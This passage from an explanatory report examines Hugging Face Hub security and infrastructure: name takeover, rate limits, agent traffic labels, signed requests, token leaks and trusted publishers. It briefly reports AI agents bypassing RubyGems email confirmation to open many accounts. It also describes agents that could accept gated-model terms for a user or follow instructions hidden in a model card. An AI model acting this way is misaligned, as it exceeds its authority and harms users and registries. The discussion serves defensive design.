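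### Which remedies protect a first download?

A client that has used a model before can compare the new files with the old ones, but a new build job or an agent with a new task has no old files to compare against, so it needs some other protection.

| Remedy | Abandoned names | Lookalike and invented names | First download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning to a commit hash | Yes, if the hash is older than the takeover | No | Only with a hash from an independent source |
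| Holding back freed names | Yes | No, unless the hub also reserves likely names | Yes |
| Verified organisations | Yes, if verification ends with the account | Mostly | Yes, for verified publishers |
| Allowlist with hashes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for listed models |
| Waiting period | For a limited time | For a limited time | Partly |

Pinning works well for existing software, which gets an error instead of the new owner's files. Unit 42 also recommends that companies keep their own copies of important models, which avoids the error when an account disappears. But pinning doesn't protect an agent that copies the hash from a lookalike's page, because that hash identifies the lookalike's files.

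Hugging Face would protect far more people with less effort if it never reissued the name of a deleted account that had published models. Nobody could then carry out the attack that Unit 42 described, even against someone following an old tutorial for the first time. Some newcomers wouldn't get the name they wanted, but that seems a minor drawback.

A hub could also reserve commonly invented names. PyPI already has a list of prohibited names, and npm puts harmless placeholders where it has removed malware. When Churilov sent PyPI an early list of more than 100 invented names, its security team replied that existing rules left only 41 of them open to registration. Hubs could find more candidates in their own logs because, as Nesbitt points out, failed requests reveal which missing names people ask for. Hubs couldn't reserve every name a model might invent, but if invented model names repeat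 as skill names do, a few hundred would cover many of the mistakes.

Hugging Face already offered organisation verification on the Hub in 2023. A client that accepts only verified organisations should avoid most impostors, if Hugging Face checks applicants carefully and the client reads the status from the Hub instead of the model card. But this rule would also exclude individuals such as TheBloke, whose converted models many people use.

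An allowlist gives the strongest protection, because somebody has reviewed each model before any client downloads it. The list has to record commit hashes, because a name can change hands. Vertex AI's green check marks were in effect an allowlist of names, and Unit 42 got its own model through by taking over one of those names. But with an allowlist, an agent can't use anything new until a reviewer approves it.

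A waiting period lets an agent use new models without a reviewer, but only after they have been public for some days. This gives people time to find malicious uploads. A one-week wait would have blocked the `Open-OSS` imitation, which Hugging Face removed soon after it started trending. It might not have blocked six related repositories that an account linked to the same campaign uploaded on 24 April, because HiddenLayer didn't report them until about two weeks later.

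Attackers can also wait before adding malware. Jiang and colleagues examined 240 malicious npm packages with deceptive names and found that in 32 of them (13.3%), the attacker added the malware five or more days after the first release. A client should therefore count the days from the upload of the exact revision it will download, so that adding malware restarts the count. It should get the upload time from the hub, because the uploader's copy of Git sets the commit date.

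Waiting delays security fixes too, so a company would need a way to let urgent updates through. The method also depends on somebody examining new uploads while everyone else waits, which is likely for a model at the top of the trending list but much less likely for one of the 2.5 million repositories that hardly anyone downloads.

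## September 2025 onward: published request limits and the cost of automated downloads

Looking up a name, a scan result or a new commit takes at least one request to the hub, and programs send far more requests than people do. By late 2024, Hugging Face was refusing some requests but had not published its limits.

In November 2024, users began reporting the error "429 Too Many Requests" when loading models, in one case on a request for Llama 3's `config.json`. A web server sends this response to a client that has made too many requests in a set time. In the forum thread *Too many requests for URL*, a user's script failed after working for weeks, and the user could only guess that uploading a large dataset earlier that day had caused it. In the thread *Git clone and HTTP and Hub API limits*, a security researcher studying several software registries reported getting the same error and finding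 no documentation of the limits.

Other users knew little more about how the blocks worked. In *How does the hub handles http error 429?*, a user who couldn't download a Mistral model on three separate days asked how long a block lasted and whether other customers of the same cloud company could have triggered it. Another user, who had once been locked out for 24 hours, doubted that Hugging Face blocked whole ranges of IP addresses. The first user later concluded that it did, and suggested turning off IPv6 as a workaround.

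### Three classes of request

Hugging Face published a table, dated September 2025, of the number of requests allowed every five minutes. Its *Hub Rate limits* divides requests into three classes, each counted separately. API requests are for tasks such as searching for models or creating repositories, "resolver" requests download files, and page requests load the website.

| Client | API | File downloads | Web pages |
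|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, per IP address | 500 | 3,000 | 100 |
| Free account | 1,000 | 5,000 | 200 |
| Enterprise Plus, per member | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

File downloads have the highest limit because loading one model can take dozens of them, and Hugging Face has optimised its servers for these requests. Web pages have the lowest limit because their readers are usually people. Even the anonymous limit allows a new page every three seconds, which is enough for a person. An agent that reads the website page by page could reach that limit quickly, and could make five times as many requests through the API.

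According to the updated *Hub Rate limits*, these figures were still current in August 2026, except those for Academia Hub, a plan for universities. Its file download limit had risen from 12,000 to 20,000 and its API limit from 2,500 to 3,000. Hugging Face warns that it may change the anonymous and free limits "depending on platform health", but gives no such warning about the paid ones. It also has separate limits on creating repositories, committing files and posting comments, which it doesn't publish because they change more often. A publisher can therefore run into a limit without knowing what it is.

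The limits count requests regardless of file size, so a configuration file of a few hundred bytes uses as much of the quota as a five-gigabyte file of weights. A dataset split into thousands of small files is therefore much more likely to exceed the limits than a large model. Hugging Face's client library made the problem worse with an unnecessary extra request. According to the release notes, *Avoid HTTP 429 on downloads + fix missing arguments in download API*, removing that request in version 1.1.3 stopped the refusals on very large datasets of small files.

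### Fixed windows and retries

Hugging Face limits requests using fixed windows. In the simplest version of this method, the server keeps a counter for each client and class of request and resets it to zero every five minutes. If the counter reaches the limit, the server returns a 429 error for further requests until the reset.

The server also sends headers, which are short fields that a program can read alongside the response. For a free account partway through a window, they might contain:

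- `RateLimit: "resolvers";r=1200;t=85`
- `RateLimit-Policy: "fixed window";"resolvers";q=5000;w=300`

The client has 1,200 of its 5,000 file requests left in the current 300-second window, which resets in 85 seconds. The headers follow a draft internet standard, so software written for other services could also use them.

Without this information, a client has to guess when to try again. Programmers commonly have it wait one second, then two, then four, but each failed attempt gives the server another request to answer. Since version 1.2.0, Hugging Face's Python library has read the header and waited exactly until the reset. Hugging Face's announcement, *Smarter Rate Limit Handling*, gives the example of a client that has used all 2,500 of its requests and is told to retry after 55 seconds. Programs that use an older version don't get this behaviour, and neither do agents that write their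 own download scripts.

If a hundred processes share one quota and all wait for the exact reset time, they resume together and may use up the next quota within seconds. Adding a short random delay to each process would spread out their requests.

A client can also use two quotas in quick succession around the boundary between two windows. If a program with a free account downloads 5,000 files in the last ten seconds of one window and another 5,000 in the first ten seconds of the next, it stays within both limits, but the server receives 10,000 requests in 20 seconds. That is 500 a second, 30 times the average of about 17 a second that the limit allows. The program still can't exceed 60,000 requests over a full hour of twelve windows.

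A rolling window would prevent the double burst, because it counts the requests made in the five minutes before each new one. The server must then store request times instead of a single number. Docker Hub, the container registry, uses a six-hour rolling window, according to Updatecli's *Docker Hub rate limit*. Hugging Face deliberately allows some bursts, which makes sense for a service whose users load whole models at once.

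### A hundred containers behind one address

Suppose a website gets a surge of visitors and its hosting system starts 100 containers, all behind one IP address and without an access token. Each container requests 40 files, for a total of 4,000 requests against a limit of 3,000. If the containers download at the same speed, each will have about 30 files when they reach the limit. None will have a complete model, so all 100 could sit idle for up to five minutes.

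The total may be higher, because each file usually takes a HEAD request as well as a GET. That would bring it to 8,000 requests, and an anonymous client would need three windows and a free account two. A container that crashes after a refusal may also restart with an empty disk and request the first 30 files again.

Adding a token is the easiest improvement. Hugging Face calls a missing token the "number one reason" users hit the limits and advises passing one to every program that downloads from the Hub. A shared cache would help more in this case. One container could download the 40 files with about 80 requests, and the other 99 could read them from the cache. If the company has pinned the model, those 99 don't need to contact the Hub at all.

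### Counting by address, account or member

The three ways of counting produce very different results for the same traffic:

| Quota belongs to | Shared network | Many cheap accounts | Swarm of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Strangers use up each other's quota | Extra accounts don't help | One quota behind one address, many if spread across addresses |
| Account | Each user has a separate quota | Each account adds a quota | One quota for all agents using the account |
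| Organisation member | Each member has a separate quota | Each extra member usually costs money | One quota for each member whose token the agents use |

When a registry counts requests by address, customers who share an address can be blocked together. This happened at Maven Central, the Java registry, on 17 June 2026, after its operator, Sonatype, tightened its limits. The registry blocked an address used by Harness, a company that runs build jobs for other businesses, because the combined requests of many Harness customers exceeded the new threshold. For about 30 minutes, every build behind that address that needed files from Maven Central failed, according to Harness' *Cloud builds are failing with 429 Too Many Requests error* (2026). Harness moved some builds to other regions and persuaded Sonatype to replace the blocks with warnings. Another build service, CircleCI, had the same problem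 in May and got its dedicated addresses exempted, according to its *Elevated 429 errors pulling from maven central* (2026).

The customers could do little themselves. Sonatype's *I think I am being grouped with other traffic* acknowledges that people on a shared network often can't see who is causing the traffic, or even which address they are using, and tells them to contact their provider first.

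According to Sonatype's *Beyond IPs*, some large organisations downloaded the same components more than half a million times a month but spread the requests over hundreds or thousands of addresses, so no single address reached the limit. Sonatype responded by grouping addresses that belong to the same organisation and applying a single limit to each group.

IPv6 makes addresses an even less reliable way to count clients. Internet providers commonly give each customer a block of 2⁶⁴ addresses, so a limit on single addresses would be easy to evade. Docker therefore counts each block as one anonymous client. If the Hub does the same, that could explain the Mistral user's problem, because several machines at a cloud company may share a block.

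Counting requests by account is fairer to people on shared networks, but free accounts are easy to multiply. Twenty of them could together download 100,000 files every five minutes, as many as one Enterprise Plus member. Agents can create accounts too. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) found in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* that in May 2026, AI agents got around the email confirmation at RubyGems, Ruby's package registry, and opened a large number of accounts.

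Sharing an account also makes it harder to find the source of a problem. PHP Boy Scout (2026), in *I blamed the agents for my rate limit*, describes running twenty agent sessions on one free GitLab account that kept hitting its rate limit. Tracing the requests showed that the agents were not the cause, although they had seemed the obvious one.

Hugging Face gives each member of a paying organisation a separate quota. On the Team plan, each member can download 20,000 files every five minutes, so ten members can download 200,000. One member's faulty script or misbehaving agents won't block the other nine. Each member costs $20 per month, according to Hugging Face's *Team & Enterprise plans*, so large numbers of accounts are expensive.

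A build job that uses an employee's token takes up that person's quota. In June 2026, Hugging Face introduced service accounts for its Enterprise customers. These accounts belong to the organisation and are meant for automated programs. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), they don't need a paid seat or affect members' quotas.

### Caches, mirrors and paid plans

A company that keeps hitting the limits can store files locally, download them from somewhere else, or pay for a higher limit. Only the first two reduce the number of downloads the hub serves.

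Caching is usually the cheapest option. Sonatype's *429 Too Many Requests and Maven Central consumption limits* warns that more retries usually make the problem worse and recommends keeping files that a build has already downloaded. Sonatype has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells caching software, but caching does reduce downloads. If 100 containers each download a 14-gigabyte model, the hub sends 1.4 terabytes. With a shared cache, it sends only 14 gigabytes.

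Sonatype's *When OSS Growth Meets Gravity* reports that two build tools, Maven and Gradle, generate 81.1% of Maven Central's traffic. Gradle checks more often for changes and frequently runs in short-lived containers that start with empty caches. It also makes it difficult for a company to direct all its projects to one shared cache. Changing either tool's default settings could therefore reduce traffic from thousands of companies at once. A similar change to Hugging Face's client library could reduce traffic to model hubs, because so many programs download through it.

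A mirror is a server that keeps copies of a registry's files for many users. It helps build jobs that have no local cache. ecosyste.ms' *Package registry proxy* is a free public service that stores downloads from registries such as PyPI and npm and doesn't require an account. It can also hold back new releases for up to seven days. For Hex, the registry for the Elixir language, that delay works only if users turn off the checks on the registry's signature and origin, because the mirror has to change a signed list. Mirrors of model hubs would need much more storage than mirrors of ordinary packages. Some companies run their own mirrors anyway, partly as a security control.

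Paying for higher limits takes the least engineering work. Hugging Face's *Network Security* explains that an Enterprise Plus customer can get the highest limits by registering its network addresses. These limits allow 500,000 file downloads per member every five minutes, 100 times the limit for a free account. But the hub must still deliver every repeated download, so a higher limit may encourage waste unless the price covers the cost of delivery.

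### Who pays for automated traffic?

Operators of ordinary software registries also faced this problem. On 23 September 2025, eight organisations, including those behind PyPI, Maven Central and Rust's crates.io, published a joint statement on who should pay, reproduced in the Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025). They attributed much of the load to build systems, security scanners and short-lived containers, and said AI agents were increasing it. They complained that a few donors covered most of the costs while large commercial users paid nothing, and proposed keeping general access open while charging heavy users for better performance or reliability.

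Running a registry is expensive even when other companies donate the bandwidth. Michael Winser, co-founder of the open-source security funder Alpha-Omega, estimated that a registry the size of crates.io could cost $5 million to $8 million a year to run, according to Slashdot's *Open Source Registries Don't Have Enough Money To Implement Basic Security*. At about 125 billion downloads a year, that is $40 to $64 per million downloads. Most of that money is spent on things other than sending files. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026) describes other work that registries need, such as removing malware, settling who owns a name and helping users. OpenSSF expects package registries to serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026.

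Maven Central has published the most detail on heavy users. In 2024, Sonatype's *Maven Central and the Tragedy of the Commons* reported that 1% of IP addresses used 83% of the bandwidth. In early 2026, less than 1% of addresses accounted for 82% of consumption, according to *Open source devs consider making hogs pay for every download* (2026). But "IP addresses don't represent people," as Sonatype's Brian Fox put it. One address may serve thousands of people, so these figures don't show that 1% of users cause most of the traffic.

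In the period Sonatype examined, Maven Central received about 108 billion requests from the networks of the three largest cloud companies and 17 billion from everyone else. Most of the cloud traffic presumably comes from customers' programs, but the companies control the networks and could add caches.

Sonatype limited the heaviest users first and plans to lower the thresholds over time. The first blocks are short, but repeated overuse can lead to a 30-day block. By comparison, a client that exceeds the Hub's published limits waits at most five minutes. Since October 2026, Sonatype has also required a paid subscription from organisations that exceed its publishing limits, according to its *Clarifying Maven Central Publisher Tiers and Commercial Use* (2026).

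It's hard to tell how much the limits have reduced traffic. Downloads from Maven Central grew by 19% in 2025, compared with 51% for PyPI and 65% for npm. Sonatype credits its limits with slowing Maven Central's growth slightly. But downloads from NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET, grew by only 17%, and Sonatype doesn't attribute that to limits.

Docker Hub has restricted downloads since November 2020, when Docker blamed excessive use on 1% to 2% of its users. Anonymous clients get 100 "pulls", or container downloads, every six hours, and free accounts get 200. Paying customers have no fixed limit. By comparison, an anonymous client of the Hugging Face Hub could make 216,000 file requests in six hours, enough to download 5,400 models at 40 requests each.

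Docker planned to introduce limits in April 2025 of 10 pulls an hour for anonymous users and 100 for free accounts, according to Masiero in *New pull limits at Docker Hub*. Over six hours, this would have cut the anonymous allowance from 100 pulls to 60 and tripled the free account allowance to 600, giving users a strong incentive to log in. After feedback from developers, Docker kept the old limits, cancelled a plan to charge for pulls and promised six months' notice of any future change (Docker, 2025).

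The Humanitarian Data Exchange, a United Nations service for data on crises, has a harder choice because it exists to make data easy to get. It has deliberately kept login requirements low. The Centre for Humanitarian Data (2026), which runs the exchange, reports that server demand in 2025 at times reached 20 to 30 times the normal level. Even after filtering, the exchange recorded four times as many unique page views as in 2024.

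The centre blocked suspicious addresses, slowed frequent requests and filtered some traffic by location. It now sorts automated visitors into wanted bots, unwanted bots and a "grey zone" of clients that can't be identified. Blocking every bot would defeat the service's purpose, because people increasingly get information from chatbots and the centre wants the answers to include accurate humanitarian data. Filtering by location could also shut out relief workers in the countries the data describes.

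### Are the limits fair?

There is a good case for some kind of limit, since one company's badly configured systems can slow down a registry for everyone. Sonatype's *Open Is Not Costless* calls rate limiting "an emergency brake" and argues that it is necessary but won't fix the funding problem. In September 2026, large technology companies pledged more support for package registries, according to OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026). Seldo (2026), in *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to*, goes further and proposes that registries charge companies and automatically pass part of the money to the software's maintainers.

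In *Maven Central is borderline unusable*, the open-source project Eclipse Dataspace Components complained of random 429 errors. It suspected that the errors came from publishing its 300 to 400 artifacts, which its previous service had handled without trouble. If a registry measures only volume, an open-source project with hundreds of components can look much like a wasteful company.

On the Hugging Face Hub, the limits push anonymous users towards accounts. Mikhail, in *Too Many Requests Error When Accessing Hugging Face API Without Authentication*, wrote that his team avoided access tokens in its tests for security reasons and asked for another way around the limits. For most teams the security risk is small, because a token that can only read public models would be of little use to a thief, but it is still one more secret to protect and it links each download to an account.

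People who need to study the whole Hub have a stronger complaint. Checking 3 million models with one API request each would take a security researcher about 21 days anonymously, ten days with a free account and just over one day with Enterprise Plus. Academia Hub's higher limit would allow it in three and a half days, but only for people at a participating university. A real check would take longer, since the Hub returns scan results for only 50 files at a time. Outside researchers found many of the malicious models and scanner flaws described earlier, so Hugging Face would probably benefit from giving them higher limits for free.

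## April to June 2026: agents are identified and stored tokens are replaced

Hugging Face can count requests from an account or address without knowing whether a build job or an agent sent them. In April 2026, its Python client library began naming the agent harness in each request, and the company started publishing figures on agent traffic. In June, it changed how programs log in, so a build job no longer needs a permanent access token in its settings.

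### How a request names its harness

Every web request can carry a User-Agent, a short text that describes the client. Since 3 April 2026, the `huggingface_hub` library has added a label such as `agent/claude-code` to this text when it runs inside a harness.

The library recognises a harness by its environment variables, which are settings that a program passes on to programs it starts. It looks these up in a public registry that Hugging Face maintains. Developers of a new harness can add it to the registry by proposing a change to one file, and installed copies of the library pick up the entry within a day. If the library detects an agent but finds no registered name, it uses the label `unknown`.

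Because programs inherit environment variables, requests from a script that an agent writes and runs will normally have the agent's label. If the user then schedules the script to run every night, its requests have no label, even though the agent wrote the script and chose the model.

Hugging Face publishes each harness's share of the labelled requests, and its share of the logged-in users behind them:

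| Harness | Requests: April | May | June | Users: April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67.8% | 6.4% | 23.9% | 54.1% | 5.8% | 25.4% |
| Codex | 10.4% | 14.1% | 19.8% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 18.5% |
| Cursor's command-line tool | 9.0% | 15.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| Unregistered tools | 4.5% | 59.8% | 37.7% | 6.2% | 54.3% | 35.2% |

Hugging Face advises against comparing April with later months because harnesses added detection at different times. But Claude Code and the unregistered tools together had a nearly constant share of users, at 60.3% in April, 60.0% in May and 60.5% in June. The swings in Claude Code's own share therefore probably also occurred because the library failed to recognise many Claude Code sessions in May and labelled them `unknown`. If so, Claude Code's June share of 23.9% is still too low.

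The two sets of shares also indicate how heavily people use each tool. In June, OpenClaw, an open-source agent, accounted for 2.3% of requests but only 0.9% of users, while Google's Antigravity accounted for 2.7% of requests and 6.4% of users. The average OpenClaw user sent about six times as many requests as the average Antigravity user. This comparison is rough because agents that don't log in are counted in the requests but not in the users.

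### Do agents make most downloads?

These figures don't show how much of the Hub's traffic comes from agents, because Hugging Face publishes only each harness's share of agent requests. A harness can double its requests while its share falls. The closest Hugging Face comes to a total is a statement on the dataset's page that agents had made "tens of millions of requests so far".

That means at most 99 million requests. The 3,000 most popular models had 2.81 billion downloads in the 30 days to 9 July. If labelled agents had made all 99 million requests in a single month, and each had counted as a download, they would account for about 3.5% of that total. The real share was probably well below 1%, because the requests were spread over about three months and included searches and uploads, and loading one model can take dozens of requests.

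Agents without a label could add a lot to this. The label covers only the Python library and `hf`, the command-line tool built on it, so an agent that contacts the Hub directly doesn't appear in the data. But unlabelled agents would need to make about 1.3 billion downloads a month for agents to account for more than half of those 2.81 billion. That seems unlikely for the spring of 2026, when so many downloads went to old models that programmers had written into scripts years earlier.

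Agent traffic has grown since then, at least for uploads. Labelled agents created about 3,000 Spaces in April and 6,500 in September, according to 凤凰网. Some of this growth may come from better labelling. Hugging Face explains in *Designing the hf CLI as an agent-optimized way to work* (2026) that it rebuilt `hf` in June to suit coding agents as well as people. An agent that switches from direct requests to `hf` starts to appear in the figures.

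A large share of model use doesn't imply a large share of downloads, because an agent may call a model hundreds of times for one task, while a server needs to download that model only once. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many AI models, reports in *State of AI 2026* (2026) that agents sent 79% of the text it handled in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025.

### Signed requests

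Operators can put any text in a client's User-Agent header. A crawler's operator can label it Claude Code, and an agent's operator can remove the label by clearing the environment variables. Hugging Face can use the label for statistics, but it would be a poor basis for deciding what a client may do.

A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is developing a more reliable method. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that automated clients sign their requests. An agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address that the operator controls. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address in the request. The server fetches the public key from that address, checks the signature, and can keep the key for later requests.

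The server can then treat the web address as the agent's identity. It can rate-limit or block that identity even if the agent changes IP addresses or shares one with other users. This would have helped the companies that Maven Central blocked because of other users' traffic, if their build jobs had signed their requests.

A valid signature proves that the signer had the right private key. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another. The proposal has no quick way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can remove the key from its list, but servers may keep accepting it until they next refresh their copies.

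At a minimum, the signature covers the server's name, the key's address, and its own start and expiry times. Anyone who obtained a signature that covers only these could attach it to a different request to the same server until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. They also let agents sign the exact file path, which would restrict a copied signature to that file.

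A company that runs agents on its own servers can keep the private key there. But coding agents such as Claude Code run on users' computers, and a key included in every copy would soon become public. Each user or employer could sign with a separate key instead, but then the signature would no longer identify the harness.

The Hub may also fall largely outside the project. The charter of the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group covers websites that mainly serve people and excludes programming interfaces, which is how most programs reach the Hub. Hugging Face could still adopt the method, but the group isn't designing it for that purpose. The work is also late. The charter set April 2026 as the date for submitting the method for approval, but the method was still a working draft in September.

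Some operators may not want to identify themselves. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let a site separate wanted from unwanted bots and limit their requests without linking each request to a particular sender. That could suit downloads of public models, where a hub mostly needs to control volume, but a hub has good reason to identify uploaders.

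### Leaked access tokens

A program has to prove that it acts for a particular account before it can upload a file or read a private one. Until June 2026, it usually did so with a stored access token. The Hub accepts a token from whoever sends it, so a thief can use it as the owner can.

Developers often leak tokens by publishing code that contains them. In 2023, Lasso Security searched public code on GitHub and the Hub and found the 1,681 working Hugging Face tokens mentioned earlier.

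Tokens can also leak from where users are supposed to keep them. Owners of Spaces can store passwords and tokens as "secrets", which the application can read but visitors can't. On 31 May 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that somebody might have accessed some of these secrets without permission. It cancelled some of the tokens and advised users to replace the others and switch to a more restricted type. In July 2026, intruders took credentials from Hugging Face's own systems.

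The damage from a leak depends on the type of token. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three:

- A read token can read everything the user can read, including private repositories and those of any organisation the user belongs to.
- A write token can also change everything the user can change.
- A fine-grained token works only for the repositories and actions that the user selects.

Hugging Face recommends fine-grained tokens for anything in production and a separate token for each application, so that the user can cancel one without disrupting the rest. Paying organisations can refuse read and write tokens, and can require an administrator to approve each new fine-grained token before it works on the organisation's repositories.

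Setting up a fine-grained token takes more thought because the user has to know in advance which repositories the program needs. This is easy for a build job that always publishes the same model, but harder for an agent, because the repositories it needs may not be clear until it has searched the Hub. A developer who has already logged in on a laptop may never choose which kind of token to give an agent, because the client library saves the token to disk and an agent running under the same account can usually use it.

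### Trusted publishers

On 8 June 2026, Hugging Face announced in *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) that build jobs could upload models without a stored token. The idea came from software package publishing. PyPI introduced it for Python in April 2023, and more than 13,000 projects had adopted it voluntarily, according to a guide by Larson of the Python Software Foundation, last updated in May 2025.

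The method relies on the company that runs the build job, such as GitHub, to vouch for it. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* gives the example of a company called Acme, which trains a model with code on GitHub and publishes the result on the Hub:

1. Someone with write access to Acme's model on the Hub adds a trusted publisher to its settings. The entry names the provider, GitHub Actions, and the GitHub repository. It can also name the branch and the workflow, which is the file of instructions for the build job.
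2. When the job runs, it asks GitHub for an identity token. This is a signed statement of which repository, branch and workflow the job belongs to.
3. The job sends the identity token to the Hub, along with the name of the model it wants to update.
4. The Hub checks GitHub's signature, confirms that GitHub issued the statement for use on the Hub, and compares the details with Acme's entry. Every detail in the entry has to match exactly.
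5. The Hub returns an access token that can change only that model and expires after 60 minutes.

The 60 minutes begin at the exchange, so a job can train for ten hours and request a token at the end. If the upload takes longer than an hour, the job has to repeat the exchange. On GitHub, recent versions of `hf` handle the exchange automatically. With other providers, such as GitLab, the job first has to obtain the identity token itself.

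The Hub records which provider and job the upload came from and attributes it to a system user called `[OIDC]`, after the OpenID Connect standard that the identity tokens follow. With a stored token, an upload by a build job looks like the work of the employee who created the token.

If the job stores no token, a thief who copies its settings gets nothing useful. But an attacker who can change the job can make it request a new token on every run. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that weaknesses in a build job "can be equivalent to credential compromise". By default, anyone who can commit freely to a GitHub repository can also edit its publishing workflow, so the security of Acme's model depends on the security of its code repository.

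Acme can reduce this risk by naming the branch and workflow in its entry, since an entry with only the repository's name accepts any workflow there. PyPI also recommends building the files in one job and uploading them in another, so that outside code used in the build can't reach the identity token. Publishers can require a person to approve each upload job before it starts. This would be especially useful where an agent edits the code, because the agent may also be able to edit the workflow.

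If a GitLab group listed as a trusted publisher disappears and someone else registers its name, PyPI still accepts the new owner's build jobs as genuine. Larson recommends that registries look up the account's permanent ID number when a publisher adds an entry, and check it as well as the name. Hugging Face's instructions use the repository's name and don't mention account numbers, so a publisher who deletes a GitHub account should also delete the matching entry on the Hub.

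A trusted publisher on PyPI belongs to the project, so it remains active after the person who added it leaves. Entries on the Hub likewise belong to a repository, and a former employee could still control the build job that an entry names. Hugging Face logs each addition and removal and shows when a job last used an entry, which helps administrators find forgotten ones.

PyPI points out that even a correctly configured trusted publisher doesn't show that the code is safe, or that nobody changed it before or after the build. Publishers still need the attestations described earlier for that.

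### Service accounts and the revocation endpoint

Service accounts followed on 12 June. If a company runs its servers with an employee's token, the servers may stop working when the employee leaves. A service account belongs to the organisation, so programs that use it keep working when staff change. According to Hugging Face, administrators can give a service account access only through fine-grained tokens, which they can replace or cancel at any time.

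The program still has to store the token, and a leaked token works until somebody cancels it. A company whose servers run at a large cloud provider may be able to avoid storing one, because Hugging Face accepts identity tokens from any provider that follows the OpenID Connect standard, including Amazon and Google. An agent on a developer's laptop usually has no such provider to issue it an identity token.

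Anyone who finds a leaked Hugging Face token can now cancel it by sending it to a public address on the Hub, even without any rights over the account. The token immediately stops working everywhere, and the Hub then emails the owner. One request can include several tokens, so researchers who repeated Lasso Security's search could cancel the tokens they found without first tracking down each owner.

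Hugging Face designed the endpoint to give the same response whether or not a token exists, so a thief can't use it to test stolen tokens. Someone with a stolen token could cancel it to disrupt the owner's service, but they could do much more harm by using it. A more serious limitation is that somebody honest has to find the token before a thief does. Cancelling the token also won't remove a file that the thief has already uploaded.

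### Who accepts the terms of a gated model?

Some publishers gate their public models, which means a user has to accept terms or get the publisher's approval before their account can download the files. This process is based on the assumption that the person who reads the terms also downloads and uses the model.

When automated clients download a gated model, the person who agreed to its terms is often not the one who uses it. Hugging Face suggests that a member of an organisation request access to the model, create a fine-grained token that can read it, and put that token in the organisation's production software. The publisher's records then show one person who agreed to the terms, but the downloads may come from hundreds of containers, and the colleagues who decide how to use the model may never have seen the terms.

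Whether the employee's agreement legally binds the company depends on the terms and the employee's authority. The token shows only that a certain account has access. Sharing the token also makes the publisher's control less precise. If the publisher withdraws the employee's access, every program that uses the token loses access too, including any that complied with the terms. Once the files are in a shared cache, other programs on the machine can load them without a token.

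Build jobs can read gated models without a stored token. The user adds a trusted publisher to their own account instead of to a repository, and the job gets a one-hour token that can't change anything or read private repositories. Access still depends on the user's agreement to the model's terms, and the job counts against the user's rate limits. In its announcement of service accounts, Hugging Face doesn't explain whether a service account can accept a model's terms itself.

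An agent that controls a browser where the user is logged in could in principle accept the terms by clicking the button, and the publisher would see the same record as if the user had read the terms and clicked it. A publisher that wants a person's informed agreement would need something the agent can't easily supply, such as a confirmation on the user's phone.

### One agent, one gated model and one dataset

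Suppose an agent at Acme has to transcribe recordings with another laboratory's gated speech model and save the results in one of Acme's datasets on the Hub. It runs for a user who can read 40 private repositories, has access to 12 gated models and can change 25 repositories. A read token alone wouldn't let the agent save its results. The other options differ a great deal in what a thief would gain:

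| Leaked credential | What the thief can read | What the thief can change | How long it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's write token | 40 private repositories and 12 gated models | 25 repositories | Until somebody cancels it |
| Fine-grained token | The speech model and the dataset | The dataset | Until somebody cancels it |
| Two trusted-publisher tokens, one for reading and one for writing | All 12 gated models and the dataset | The dataset | At most 60 minutes |
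| Service account's fine-grained token | The speech model, if the account can get access, and the dataset | The dataset | Until somebody cancels it |

If nobody notices the leak for 30 days, the write token exposes 25 repositories to changes the whole time. The fine-grained token exposes one repository for the same period, and the trusted publisher's token exposes it for an hour at most.

The shorter lifetime gives less protection than one might expect from these numbers, because a thief with a script can replace a dataset in a few seconds. It helps most when someone finds the leaked token later, for example in an old log file. Restricting the token to one dataset limits the damage even if the thief acts immediately.

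The trusted publisher also gives less precise control over reading, because its token can read every gated model available to the user, while a fine-grained token can be limited to the speech model. The best combination for Acme is probably a fine-grained token for the model and a trusted publisher for the dataset. Someone who stole the stored token could then read only one model, which other people can also request, and the token that can change data expires within the hour. This works only if the agent runs in a build job or on a server whose provider issues identity tokens. On a laptop, one fine-grained token for both tasks is the practical choice.

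An attacker may not need to steal a token, because an agent that follows instructions hidden in a model card uses its own token to do what the attacker wants. A short token lifetime doesn't prevent this, since the token is still valid while the agent is working. The agent could damage 25 repositories with the write token, but only the dataset with the other credentials.

Acme could reduce even that risk by letting the agent propose changes without making them. Hugging Face lets outside applications ask a user for specific permissions, including permission to open pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody has to accept. A person would then review each batch of transcripts. Another permission lets an application create new repositories and use only those, so the agent could save its results in a new dataset without having access to the old ones.

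### Which agent, for whom and for what task?

Suppose Acme later finds false transcripts in the dataset and wants to know how they got there. If the agent used the employee's token, the Hub attributes the change to that employee. The label on the request may show that it came through Claude Code, but if the employee had twenty sessions running that day, the label doesn't show which one made the change or what instructions it had.

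Some of the newer credentials come closer to identifying the agent. A trusted publisher's record identifies the build job. A token that an application obtains with the user's permission is tied to both the application and the user, so a company that registers each of its agents as a separate application could tell them apart. Enterprise customers can also have a central system issue tokens on behalf of their members. These tokens last eight hours by default and appear in the organisation's audit log, but the member doesn't have to approve each one, so the log doesn't prove that the member asked for the work. Anyone who steals the central system's secret can issue tokens for every member. The tokens work only on the organisation's own repositories, so Acme's agent couldn't use one to download the speech model.

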